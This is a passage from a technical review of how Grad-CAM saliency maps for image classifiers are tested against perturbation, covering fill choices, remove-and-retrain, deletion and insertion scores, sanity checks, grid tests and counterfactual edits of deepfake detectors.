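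Jain and colleagues found the same confusion in LIME, a method that masks random sets of regions and fits a simple model to the changes in output. They ran it on a ResNet-50 with eight fill colours. The top regions for different colours agreed hardly more than random choices would. Masking the top regions flipped the predictions about as fast as masking random ones.

The choice of fill can also determine which explanation method appears best. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ranked more than 15 methods on a ResNet-50 by how fast the class score fell as they replaced each method's top pixels. The ranking changed with the fill. They prove that this happens even when the score is a weighted sum of the pixels. Setting pixel $i$ to zero lowers such a score by $w_i x_i$, its weight times its value, while adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes it by $0.5\,w_i$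 on average.

Suppose one pixel has a weight of 5 and a value of 0.1, and another has a weight of 1 and a value of 0.9. Setting each to zero lowers the score by 0.5 and 0.9, so the second pixel looks more important. Adding noise of size 0.5 to each changes the score by 2.5 and 0.5, so the first looks more important. Both results are correct because they are the effects of different changes.

Picard and colleagues want a fill that removes information but keeps the image familiar to the network. Among the fixed fills they tested, those that lowered the scores most also moved the images furthest from the training data. They propose tailoring the fill to each network, using an image that brings all the inputs to the network's final layer to zero.

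In ResNet-18, whose last activations are never negative, such an image would set all 49 cells to zero and leave every class score equal to its bias term. This holds only for the whole image, because when a piece of it is placed in a photograph, the cells over that piece also depend on the surrounding pixels.

### Retraining after the removal

Hooker and colleagues turned retraining into a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It takes these steps:

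1. Compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top share of pixels in each image, for example 30%, with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images, five times over.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

If the map found the informative pixels, a network retrained without them should do badly. Using artificial data in which 4 of 16 features were useful, Hooker and colleagues removed the useless features first. The original model's accuracy soon fell, which wrongly suggested that these features mattered. Retrained models lost no accuracy until useful features were removed.

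Retraining addresses the problem of unfamiliar pictures, but the network under test is then no longer the one that produced the maps, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. *GANMEX* (2020) says the result indicates the key features of the dataset rather than of a particular model. As with the retrained networks in CasCAM, a new network may learn to use evidence that the original did not.

ROAR is also sensitive to the shape of the removed region. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) reports that retrained networks classified 72.7% of bird photographs correctly when a random 30% of the pixels were removed, but only 43.8% when one random rectangle of the same area was removed. Neither removal used any information about the network.

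Song and colleagues then blurred the saliency maps. Blurring a map can't add information about the network, yet the new networks did worse in 76 of 81 comparisons, which counts as a better ROAR score. Blurring had no consistent effect on Grad-CAM, whose maps are already coarse.

This weakens a favourable result for Grad-CAM. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on small photographs, and Grad-CAM scored slightly better than the paper's own method. After smoothing, that method's maps did about as well as Grad-CAM's.

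Shape had the opposite effect in the experiment without retraining, where scattered black squares did more damage than clustered ones. A network trained without such squares may respond to them as a pattern. A network trained on images with gaps can fill in small gaps from neighbouring pixels but can't recover a large missing block. Either way, comparing regions of different shapes can mislead even if their areas match.

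### Generated content as a fill

Inpainting keeps the original network and makes the altered picture look natural. In an example from Agarwal and Nguyen, greying out parts of the background in a photograph of a freight car lowered the probability of "freight car" from 0.832 to 0.003, although the car was still in view. The probability fell less when a generator filled those parts with new background, and it collapsed only when the generator removed the car itself.

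A generator that fills in the masked region can put back the evidence the mask removed. Balasubramanian and Feizi point out that if someone masks a dog's snout, the most likely completion is another snout. Picard and colleagues describe a classifier that tells huskies from wolves by the snow. Inpainting the snow produces more snow, and inpainting the dog adds snow where there was none, so neither test would show that the network depends on snow.

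Agarwal and Nguyen also found that their generator could replace a bird with plausible background, but when they used it to fill in the background around a bird, it put feathers and beaks there. This makes it unsuitable for tests that keep only the highlighted region, though newer generators may do better.

More realistic infill doesn't always lead to better maps. In *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, Phang, Park and Geras (2020) trained a network to draw masks that change a fixed ResNet-50's output. Boxes drawn from the masks missed the object in 36.1% of images without any infill, 36.2% with blur, and 39.4% and 39.6% with two generators. These localisation errors don't show which infill is best for measuring a region's effect.

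### Changing the image by degrees

Penzel and Denzler (2026), in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, change a property of the image in small steps. In one experiment, an image editor that follows written instructions gradually darkened a dog's fur while a classifier labelled each version. Their score is the average size of the slope along the way:

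$$\frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \left| \nabla_x F(I_x) \right|$$

Here $X$ is the set of steps, $I_x$ is the image at step $x$, and $F$ is the network's output. Intermediate steps can reveal effects that a single before-and-after comparison misses. In the paper's example, someone's hair changes from brown to grey to white. An age classifier might predict a higher age for grey hair, then a lower one again for white, since some young people dye their hair white. Comparing only the first and last images would show no effect.

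Random jumps in the output can also produce a high score. Penzel and Denzler therefore shuffle the outputs 10,000 times and compare the scores of the shuffled sequences with the score of the original sequence. An orderly response can be distinguished from random jumps because its neighbouring outputs differ much less than they do after shuffling.

They also blended colourful patches into photographs of melanomas, at increasing strength. In a well-known collection, such patches appear mainly beside harmless moles, so a network can learn to treat them as a sign that a mole is harmless. A ResNet-18 trained on data with this bias scored 0.0053, compared with 0.0006 for one trained without the patches. The scores for EfficientNet-B0 were 0.0050 and 0.0002, respectively.

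Penzel and Denzler then tried to predict from each method's result whether adding a patch would change the network's output. Their score was right 95.5% of the time on ResNet-18 and 94.3% on EfficientNet-B0. Predictions based on how much the Grad-CAM map changed when the patch was added were right 80.0% and 79.0% of the time. The comparison favors their score because it is calculated from the outputs that the patch produces, so the result mostly confirms that measuring an effect is more reliable than inferring it from a heatmap.

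The method requires someone to name a property in advance, and an editor may change other things along with it. One could instead blur the region that Grad-CAM highlighted, increasing the strength step by step. This shows whether the effect grows steadily or appears all at once, but the stronger blurs still produce unfamiliar images.

### A sound test of one masked region

Since no fill is neutral, the way to separate its effect from the region's is to use the same fill elsewhere in the same photograph. For a mask $R$ and $n$ control regions $R_1, \dots, R_n$, the quantity of interest is

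$$D = \Delta_c(R) - \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \Delta_c(R_j)$$

where $\Delta_c$ is the fall in the class score. The controls need the same area and shape as the mask. Moving the whole mask to random positions that don't overlap the original achieves both, as long as the mask is small enough to fit. With 19 such controls, a region that has no special importance would have the largest effect of the 20 about one time in 20.

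In *When, Where, and Why*, Kataria, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) test a model that describes faces in videos. They take the frame that matters most to a prediction, blur the 10% of patches that receive the most attention from the model, and check whether the prediction changes. As an equal-area control, they blur random regions of the same area. Blurring the high-attention patches changed the prediction 1.44 to 1.93 times as often as blurring random regions, depending on the task. A similar test on whole frames gave ratios of 1.28 to 1.76.

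These maps come from attention weights, not Grad-CAM, but the comparison works the same way for either. The ratios favour the maps, though not overwhelmingly. A ratio of 1.5 could mean 60% against 40% or 3% against 2%, so the underlying rates also matter. The high-attention patches also fall on the face more often than expected by chance, so random regions within the face would have been a harder comparison.

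A low-saliency region is a useful second control. Kibria and Lafond mask the most salient parts of the image in one series and the least salient in another. However, the low-saliency region is often plain background, where a grey square changes little, so masking the salient region can easily have a larger effect. Cells close to zero in the signed map are a safer choice than zeros in the finished map, some of which were negative before the ReLU.

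*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) recommends comparing a map with the best trivial alternative, not just with a random map. For photographs, a central block the same size as the mask is a good candidate. Any overlap between the two is worth reporting.

Repeating the test with several fills shows whether the result depends on one of them. The figures in this table are invented:

| Fill | Fall for the highlighted region | Average fall for the controls | Difference $D$ |
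|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Blur | 2.2 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Inpainting | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

The region appears twice as important when filled with grey as when inpainted, but most of the grey fill's effect occurs wherever the patch is placed. Subtracting the effect of a patch placed elsewhere gives differences that agree much better between the two fills. This correction is rough, since a grey square may disturb the network more on fur than on sky. If the differences had disagreed, the report would need to give each one with its fill.

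The complementary test keeps the highlighted region and replaces everything else, again with control regions for comparison. It measures whether the region is sufficient for the prediction, while the removal test measures whether it is necessary. Phang and colleagues got better results by combining the two goals. Masks trained for either one alone missed the object in about 40% of images, compared with 35.7% for masks trained for both.

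The fill matters even more here because it covers most of the picture. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) kept only the salient pixels of ten images and measured how similar the network's internal representation remained to the original. The average similarity was 0.740 with grey around the pixels and 0.918 with blur. The higher figure doesn't show that blur is the better fill, because blur preserves some of the original information and the method also fitted its masks using blur. Running the network on an image made entirely of the fill gives a reference point. Picard and colleagues found that for most of their fills, the network still predicted some class with confidence on such an image.

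Each run should record the class score, its lead over the closest rival class and the predicted label, because perturbing a region can change the class score a lot while having little effect on the decision.

It also helps to choose the class in advance. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, notes that results can depend on whether one tracks the predicted or the true class. The predicted class is the natural choice for explaining what the network did, even when the prediction is wrong.

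These tests take fewer runs than a full occlusion map. The 22 regions tested are the Grad-CAM region, 19 random regions, one low-saliency region and a central block. Removing each region with three different fills takes 66 runs. Keeping only each region, with grey and blur but not inpainting, takes another 44. The original image and two images made entirely of fill bring the total to 113, compared with 625 for the sliding square described earlier. Agarwal and Nguyen's generator takes about 0.2 seconds per picture, so inpainting adds about four seconds.

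## How well the maps predict the measured effect of perturbation

A perturbation test on one photograph checks the Grad-CAM map for that photograph only. To learn how far to trust Grad-CAM in general, researchers have compared its maps with the measured effects of perturbation on hundreds or thousands of images, and have built test cases where they already know the right answer. Grad-CAM ranks first on some of these tests and does worse than a random ordering of regions on others, partly because the tests measure different things.

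### Agreement with occlusion maps

Selvaraju and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in the Grad-CAM paper. Using occlusion maps as the reference, they computed the rank correlation between these maps and those of five other methods on 2,510 photographs from the PASCAL VOC 2007 collection. A rank correlation is 1 if two maps put all locations in the same order, and close to 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

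| Method | Rank correlation with occlusion |
|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.261 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.254 |
| c-MWP | 0.220 |
| CAM | 0.208 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.168 |

Guided backpropagation is a pixel-gradient method that drops negative gradients at every ReLU during the backward pass. Guided Grad-CAM adds its pixel detail to Grad-CAM, but this raised the correlation by only 0.007.

Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM is more faithful than the earlier methods. The order of the methods in the table supports this, but all the correlations are weak. The ranking in a Grad-CAM map accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the occlusion ranking (0.254 squared). The comparison also lacks a trivial baseline, such as a blob in the centre of the picture.

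A weak rank correlation doesn't make a map useless for choosing a region, because the order of the unimportant locations counts as much as the order of the important ones. Suppose a map ranked the top tenth of locations exactly as occlusion does and shuffled all the others. The rank correlation would be

$$1 - 0.9^3 = 0.271$$

which is close to the published figures. Such a map would be an excellent guide to where to perturb. But a map that was slightly informative everywhere and picked a mediocre top region could have the same correlation. Comparing only the top regions of the two maps would tell these cases apart.

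Agreement was much better for a model that answers questions about pictures. Grad-CAM's rank correlation with occlusion was 0.60 for this model, compared with 0.42 for guided backpropagation. Selvaraju and colleagues also compared the model's Grad-CAM maps with records of where people looked to answer the same questions, and found a correlation of 0.136. The maps therefore matched the model's measured responses better than they matched human attention, as one would want from a faithful explanation.

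### How deletion and insertion scores work

The deletion test removes pixels from an image in order of saliency, highest first, and records the probability of the class at each step. The insertion test starts from a fully perturbed image and restores the pixels in the same order. Each score is the area under the resulting curve:

$$\mathrm{Del} = \int_0^1 p_c\left(x^{-t}\right) dt, \qquad \mathrm{Ins} = \int_0^1 p_c\left(x^{+t}\right) dt$$

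Here $x^{-t}$ is the image without its top-ranked fraction $t$ of pixels, and $x^{+t}$ is the image with only that fraction. A good map should have a low deletion score, because removing the top-ranked pixels lowers the probability early, and a high insertion score, because adding them raises it early.

If both tests use the same fill, insertion is equivalent to deleting pixels in reverse order, from lowest-ranked to highest. For example, an image with only its top 30% of pixels inserted is the same as one with its bottom 70% deleted. The deletion score therefore depends on how much damage is done by removing the highest-ranked pixels first, and the insertion score on how much is done by removing the lowest-ranked first. Since a random order reversed is still random, it should score about the same on both.

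The two scores correspond loosely to necessary and sufficient regions, and they can disagree. In a small example, an image is divided into ten equal tiles, two of which contain a cue, and the probability is either 1 or 0. The network may need only one cue or both. The table gives the scores for a map that ranks both cues first and one that ranks one cue first and the other last.

| Order | One cue is enough: insertion | One cue is enough: deletion | Both cues needed: insertion | Both cues needed: deletion |
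|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues first | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| One first, one last | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A method can score well on the insertion test and badly on the deletion test, or the reverse, because of how the network combines its evidence. When the network needs only one cue, the second map gets the best possible insertion score and the worst possible deletion score. When it needs both cues, the same map does very well on deletion and very badly on insertion.

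### First on insertion, last on deletion

Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, compared 11 methods on three networks: ResNet-50, the vision transformer ViT-Base, and the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. They randomly selected 5,000 ImageNet photographs and scored the maps only for those the network classified correctly. The table shows results for seven of the methods on ResNet-50.

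| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.630 | 0.165 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.564 | 0.083 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.501 | 0.058 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.320 | 0.055 |
| Occlusion | 0.248 | 0.073 |
| Plain pixel gradients | 0.187 | 0.086 |
| Integrated gradients in random directions | 0.149 | 0.082 |

Integrated gradients adds up the pixel gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over 25 noisy copies of the image. Grad-CAM had the best insertion score and the worst deletion score of the 11 methods.

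This could mean that Grad-CAM is good at finding sufficient regions but bad at finding necessary ones. The example with two cues gives a possible reason. If a dog's face and body are each enough for the prediction and the map peaks on the face, the deletion test removes the face first, and the body can still support the prediction.

But the shape of the maps could produce the same scores. In the deletion test, a pixel-level method removes thousands of isolated pixels, which damages the texture of the whole picture, while Grad-CAM removes one compact region and leaves the rest intact. Grad-CAM has the advantage in the insertion test, because it restores a clean piece of the photograph, while a pixel-level method restores only scattered pixels.

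Several of the scores fit this second explanation. Kowsar and colleagues included integration in random directions as a lower bound, yet it beat Grad-CAM on deletion by 0.082 to 0.165. Averaging over noisy copies, which makes maps smoother, raised the insertion score of plain gradients from 0.187 to 0.564 and that of integrated gradients from 0.320 to 0.501, but barely changed their deletion scores. Some of that gain may come from removing real errors as well as from the smoother shape. Occlusion measures the effect of covering each 10-pixel square, yet it scored far below Grad-CAM on insertion, so knowing the effect of each small square alone is evidently not enough to score well.

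Results on the other two networks also hint that a coarse map worsens Grad-CAM's deletion score. Grad-CAM was again the worst method on deletion for CLIP (0.248), but it came fourth for ViT-Base (0.138, just ahead of integrated gradients at 0.143). CLIP's patches are 32 pixels wide, so its map has 7 by 7 cells, like that of ResNet-50. The benchmark's supplement lists a ViT-Base with 16-pixel patches, which would give a finer map of 14 by 14 cells and so a less compact first removal. However, the main paper gives ViT-Base's patch size as 32 pixels too, and the networks differ in many other ways.

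This pattern varies between image collections. Kowsar and colleagues repeated the tests on ten collections of small medical images, enlarged to 224 pixels. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had the worst insertion score and the best deletion score of all 11 methods for breast ultrasound (0.474 and 0.411) and for tissue slides (0.326 and 0.306). For skin lesions, it had the worst deletion score, 0.351, while no other method scored above 0.119. How well Grad-CAM appears to find necessary regions can therefore depend on the image collection, even with the same type of network.

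The overall ranking in this benchmark deserves less weight than the separate scores. It averages each method's rank over six measures. Two of these have identical values for every method, although one measures confidence and the other correctness, so one column is probably a copy of the other. Grad-CAM ranks first on both for ResNet-50. Its average rank on ImageNet is 4.50 in the supplement but 2.67 in the main text.

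### A leaf-disease network that did worse than random on deletion

In *AgroVisNet*, Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) trained a small convolutional network, with about 290,000 parameters, to recognise diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd from photographs taken against a plain background. They scored Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and a random order, the simplest control, on 200 test images.

| Test | The two methods | Random order |
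|---|---|---|
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.932 and 0.925 | 0.902 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.356 and 0.340 | 0.225 |

The maps did slightly better than the random order on insertion and clearly worse on deletion. Mandal and colleagues explain that a leaf fills most of the frame and shows signs of disease all over, so the network can still recognise the disease after losing a compact region. They consider insertion the more informative test for such pictures.

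Their explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and the difference in shape would explain the deletion scores as well. Perturbing randomly chosen pixels damages the texture of every part of the leaf. A fairer control would move the same map to another part of the leaf.

The random order scored 0.902 on insertion and 0.225 on deletion, but the two scores should be about equal if both tests used the same fill and the same kind of random pattern. The deletion test must have used a much harsher fill than the blurred image from which insertion starts, or a different pattern. The blur probably left a good deal of evidence in place, since the network still classified more than 90% of test images correctly at the fourth of five levels of blur in a separate experiment. Even a perfect map could have improved on the random order's insertion score by less than 0.1.

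Mandal and colleagues also multiplied the image by the normalised map and recorded how far the network's confidence fell. It fell by 41.5% with Grad-CAM and by 61.6% with Grad-CAM++, which they take as a sign that Grad-CAM is more faithful. But Grad-CAM's maps are also broader, so they leave more of the leaf visible, and the comparison doesn't correct for area.

### Networks with random weights

Some tests avoid choosing a fill for the perturbed region by using cases with a known answer. The simplest, which Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018, compares a trained network's maps with those of a network with random weights. The random network has learned nothing, so its maps should look different. The test exposes methods that work like edge detectors, whose maps depend on the photograph and hardly at all on the model.

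*Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (Re Depaolini and Hasson, 2026) reports that Grad-CAM passes this test. Mandal and colleagues found the same with their leaf network. When they replaced the weights of the output layer and the last stage with random numbers, the maps became nearly uniform and no longer followed the leaf.

For ResNet-18, part of this result follows from the formula. Each cell of the signed map is a sum of activations multiplied by final-layer weights, so changing those weights normally changes the map. The map need not change much, though, because even with random final weights its largest values, positive or negative, tend to occur where the activations are strongest, which is often on the object.

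Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the test images can distort the result of comparing maps from trained and random networks. If each image shows a single handwritten digit on an empty background, a correct map for a trained network highlights the digit. A map for a random network may highlight it too, because the image contains nothing else to respond to. The two maps then look alike even if the method is sound.

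They describe the problem in the language of causal graphs. The question is whether the choice of model affects the map. But the task (a set of images with their labels) influences both the trained model and the images used for the test, so it is a confounder, a common cause that can distort the comparison. Their remedy is to average over tasks:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big( S(x; M_t) - S(x; M') \big) \Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

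Here $S(x; M)$ is the saliency map for image $x$ and model $M$, $M_t$ is a model trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is an untrained model. The ordinary test uses a single natural task. Yona and Greenfeld added artificial tasks, such as deciding whether the bottom half of a digit is missing.

One experiment used images made by joining two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon. A ResNet-18 was fine-tuned to name whichever one belonged to a chosen group of classes. The espresso belonged to that group, so a correct map should cover it and ignore the baboon. In the published examples, the fine-tuned network's maps covered only the espresso, while the maps from an untrained network and an ordinary pretrained one covered both. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, passed these tests.

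They tested only guided backpropagation and plain gradients, so their experiments don't show whether Grad-CAM should have passed. But they also suspect that requiring a map to change when the weights change is too weak a test to separate good methods from bad ones, since any method whose output depends on the weights can pass it. A Grad-CAM map could change completely and still be wrong, both before and after the weights change, about the effect of covering a region.

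### Grids of photographs

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, built a harder test from four photographs arranged in a 2 by 2 grid. They used only photographs that the network had classified with a confidence of at least 0.99. For the class of one photograph, they measured the share of the positive map values that fell on it:

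$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p \in x_i} A^+(p)}{\sum_{j=1}^{4} \sum_{p \in x_j} A^+(p)}$$

where $A^+(p)$ is the positive value at pixel $p$ and $x_i$ is the photograph in position $i$. A perfect map would score 1 and an even one 0.25.

When the four photographs showed different classes, Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer did well on VGG19 and ResNet-152. Integrated gradients did poorly when computed at the input pixels, but about as well as Grad-CAM when computed at that layer. Comparisons like the one by Kowsar and colleagues, which use Grad-CAM at the last layer and integrated gradients at the pixels, therefore can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the layer.

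In ResNet-18, the class score is linear in the layer4 activations, so integrating its gradient from zero gives each cell the same value as the signed Grad-CAM map.

Rao and colleagues also blurred the pixel-level maps of integrated gradients. On VGG19, with a blur kernel 257 pixels wide on a grid 448 pixels wide, these maps localised better than Grad-CAM did at the last layer. Blurring also raised the correlation between the two methods' scores across grids from 0.3 to 0.78. It helped on ResNet-18 too. Much of the difference between Grad-CAM maps and noisy pixel-level maps may therefore be smoothness, which probably also explains Grad-CAM's high insertion score.

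A low score on an ordinary grid doesn't prove that the map is wrong. In one grid with two breeds of dog in opposite corners, covering the second dog changed the network's score for the first dog's breed. A map that marked both dogs was therefore right about the network, although the test counts the part on the second dog as an error.

In a version of the test called DiFull, Rao and colleagues passed each of the four photographs through the convolutional layers separately and gave each its own output layer, so that the other three could not affect its score. They also put photographs of the same class in the top left and bottom right corners. Grad-CAM marked both when explaining the top left photograph's class score, although only the top left photograph could influence it.

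Averaging the gradients causes this problem, as it did in the network with a blind region. If the two photographs activate the class equally and the other two don't activate it at all, Grad-CAM scores 0.5 when the correct score is 1. LayerCAM avoids the problem because it doesn't average the gradients.

### A planted marker

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026), a set of lecture notes written largely by an AI model, tests whether Grad-CAM can expose a shortcut. A small convolutional network learns to tell cats from automobiles in tiny photographs, with 300 training images per class. Every automobile image in the training set has a white 5-by-5-pixel square in its top left corner. A second network learns from the same photographs without the square.

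The first network learned the shortcut. It classified 98.0% of test images correctly when the automobiles had the marker and 63.0% when they didn't. The second network's accuracy was 83.5% with the marker and 86.5% without it. Birchfield then counted the maps whose brightest point fell inside the marker's 5 by 5 area.

| Network | Test images | Pixel gradients | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the marker | with marker | 0% | 0% |
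| Trained with the marker | with marker | 96% | 100% |
| Trained with the marker | without marker | 56% | 92% |

Grad-CAM clearly succeeded in the first two rows, where it highlighted the marker every time in the network that relied on the marker and never in the network that didn't.

The last row is harder to interpret. Grad-CAM's peak fell on the marker's usual place in 92% of images that had no marker. Birchfield counts this as a strength because, even when the marker is absent, the map reveals the network's dependence on the corner. That is useful for auditing the network. But someone using the map to explain one of these predictions would conclude that the main evidence for it was whatever is in the corner, perhaps a patch of sky.

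That conclusion might be partly right, since a network that has learned to detect a marker can also use its absence as evidence. Perturbing the corner would help settle the question, but the result would depend on the fill. A white square would imitate the marker and could change the prediction to "automobile", while a different patch of sky might have no effect. The experiment doesn't include this perturbation, so the 92% measures only where the map peaks, not how much the pixels there contributed.

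### Similar predictions, different maps

Re Depaolini and Hasson examined whether networks that make nearly the same predictions also produce similar maps, using networks that predict how authentic people will find AI-generated pictures. They started from six pretrained networks, including ResNet-152 and EfficientNet-B3, and left the convolutional layers unchanged. They added a small output network with two hidden layers to each, and trained it ten times from different random starting points on different splits of 1,367 images.

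Repeated training of the same architecture usually gave similar Grad-CAM maps, but the masks varied more than the correlations suggest.

| Network | Correlation between predictions | Correlation between maps | IoU of the top 5% of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.41 |

Two masks of equal size with an IoU of 0.46 share about 63% of their pixels. Perturbing the top 5% of pixels for two training runs of EfficientNet-B3 would therefore change noticeably different regions. The convolutional layers were identical in both runs, so all the variation came from the output network and the selection of channels to keep. Training the whole network from scratch could well produce more variation.

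Agreement between architectures was generally weak, even for networks that predicted the ratings about equally well. Re Depaolini and Hasson conclude that good predictions are not enough to identify the explanation, and that a heatmap from one successful model is weak evidence about the cues people use.

Grad-CAM maps may differ between architectures because the networks rely on different evidence, so the disagreement doesn't show that the maps misdescribe their own networks. For instance, the two VGG networks predicted authenticity almost entirely through image quality, while the others captured something beyond it. Maps made by masking small squares and measuring the change in output agreed even less between architectures, with average correlations near zero except for the two VGG networks. The networks may respond to different regions, or these finer maps may be noisier. Judging Grad-CAM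 as a guide to perturbation would require comparing its map with the masking map of the same network.

### Moving a map on purpose

Training can also change the map deliberately. Heo and colleagues showed in 2019 that fine-tuning can shift the heatmaps of a network, including its Grad-CAM maps, while its accuracy hardly falls. They added a penalty to the usual training loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} + \lambda \times \text{map penalty}$$

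The penalty is small when the map looks the way the attacker wants, for instance when it highlights the edge of the picture. $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. Training then adjusts the weights to change the map while preserving the predictions.

In a network like ResNet-18, a Grad-CAM map can peak in a cell because of a feature map that has no effect on the softmax probabilities. Suppose one feature map always has an activation of 49 in the top left cell and 0 everywhere else, and a weight of 10 for every class. It adds 10 to the top left cell of every class's map and 10 to every class score. The softmax probabilities don't change, but on most images the map now peaks in the corner. A convolutional network can produce such a feature map because the padding around the image lets it locate the corner.

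Subtracting one class's signed map from another's would remove this addition. But fine-tuning can also move the evidence for a single class to different cells, and subtraction wouldn't undo that. For example, if four cells contribute 3, 1, 0 and 0 to the score, changing their contributions to 0, 0, 1 and 3 leaves the total at 4. Evidence can move this far because the receptive fields at layer4 are wide enough for a cell on one side of the image to respond to a dog on the other.

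In both cases the signed map still adds up exactly to the class score, so the code check described earlier would not detect the manipulation. Perturbing the pixels would reveal it, because covering the dog would still lower the score, while covering the highlighted region might have no effect.

### Evidence from ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0

Most of these results come from other networks. How far they carry over depends partly on whether the network ends in average pooling and one linear layer, because the Grad-CAM map is exact at the level of cells in networks with that ending.

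| Finding | Networks | Ends like the running examples |
|---|---|---|
| Weak correlation with occlusion | VGG-16, AlexNet | no |
| Best on insertion, worst on deletion | ResNet-50 | yes |
| Worse than a random order on deletion | AgroVisNet | no (two kinds of pooling) |
| Marks a photograph that cannot affect the score | VGG19, ResNet-152 with separate outputs | no |
| Maps differ between architectures | six networks with added hidden layers | no |

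The ResNet-50 result is the most likely to hold for ResNet-18, which has the same kind of final layers and the same 7 by 7 grid. The correlation with occlusion might be higher on ResNet-18 than on VGG-16 because ResNet-18 lacks one source of error, but wide receptive fields would still make the map differ from the measured effects.

The grid tests also provide direct evidence about ResNet-18. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* tested ResNet-18 and VGG11, and a later version of the study tested seven networks, including ResNet-18, at every depth. Grad-CAM located the right photograph poorly at most depths and well only near the last layer, which supports taking ResNet-18's maps from layer4. The failure on disconnected grids doesn't apply to an unmodified ResNet-18, because its average pooling covers the whole image. A second dog in the corner therefore affects the score and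 belongs on the map.

There is less direct evidence for EfficientNet-B0. *Seeing Isn't Always Believing* (Panboonyuen, 2026) compared Grad-CAM maps from five networks, including EfficientNet-B0, that classify lung CT scans as normal, benign or malignant. The paper defines a perturbation measure, the fall in the class score after darkening the image in proportion to the map, but its findings about the maps are descriptions of ten example scans. Three of the first five scans showed malignant tumours, and EfficientNet-B0's map marked the tumour in one of these and missed it in the other two. In the remaining five scans, its map sometimes highlighted the background.

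These descriptions compare the maps with the tumours, which does not test faithfulness. EfficientNet-B0 was also the least accurate of the five networks, at 83%. The paper's conclusions also conflict. According to the abstract, Grad-CAM becomes much less faithful on the vision transformer, but in the discussion of the examples that network's maps are described as the most precise.

Penzel and Denzler's experiment with coloured patches covered both running examples, and changes in the Grad-CAM map predicted its outcomes about 80% of the time. But measuring those changes required a second map, computed after the patch was added, so the experiment doesn't show how well the original map alone would have predicted the effect.

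## Using the masks to guide image edits and training

Several recent methods use a Grad-CAM map, or a similar map, to choose where to edit a picture or what to hide from a network during training. Their success doesn't by itself show that the highlighted region caused the original prediction. Showing that requires comparisons that most of these studies didn't make.

### A deepfake detector's map as an editing mask

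Ntrougkas, Mezaris and Patras (2026), in *Counter-DECEIVR*, set out to explain deepfake detectors, classifiers that judge whether a picture of a face is real or manipulated. A heatmap is of limited use here, because people often can't see the traces that give a manipulated picture away. Their method instead edits the picture until the verdict changes from fake to real. It relies on a rectified flow model, an image generator that turns noise into a picture along nearly straight paths, and takes these steps:

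1. Compute the detector's Grad-CAM map for its verdict on the original picture, at the last feature map before the classification head.
2. Equalise the map's histogram, which replaces each value by roughly its rank, and adjust the result so that it averages 0.5. This is the soft mask $M$.
3. Run the generator backwards to turn the picture into noise.
4. Run it forwards again in 28 steps. Up to a chosen step, pull everything towards the original picture. After that, let the generator move freely where the mask is high, and push it towards a "real" verdict.
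5. Run the detector on the finished picture.

In the guided part of step 4, each change to the generator's internal version of the picture is

$$\Delta X = M \odot \left( v - \xi \lVert v \rVert \hat{g} \right) + (1 - M) \odot r$$

Here $v$ is the step the generator would take by itself, $r$ is a step back towards the original, and $\hat{g}$ is the direction that most increases the detector's error with respect to a "real" verdict, scaled to length 1. The number $\xi$ starts at 0.1 and shrinks to 0.05, so the push is always small compared with the generator's own step.

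Every mask averages 0.5, so a map with one sharp peak and a nearly flat map produce masks with the same total weight, equal to half the number of pixels. The mask makes the edit strongest at the highest-ranked pixels but doesn't limit it to them. If the ranks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a pixel that ranks above only 30% of the others is still edited at 30% of full strength.

Ntrougkas and colleagues tested the mask on manipulated faces that an EfficientNet-based detector had classified correctly. They used five measures:

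- Flip rate is the share of pictures whose verdict changes to "real".
- COUT (counterfactual transition) measures how few pixels it takes to change the verdict. It copies the edited pixels into the original in ten steps, most changed first, and subtracts the old class's average score from the new one's. If the verdict flips completely at the first step, COUT is 0.9, and if it flips only at the last, −0.9.
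- FID compares the statistics of the edited pictures with those of the originals, and is lower when they are more alike.
- LPIPS measures how different each edited picture looks from its original.
- SSIM measures how much of the original's structure remains, and is 1 for identical pictures.

| Edit | Flip rate | COUT | FID | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 100% | 0.617 | 21.25 | 0.057 | 0.866 |
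| Grad-CAM mask | 99.8% | 0.815 | 18.65 | 0.036 | 0.963 |

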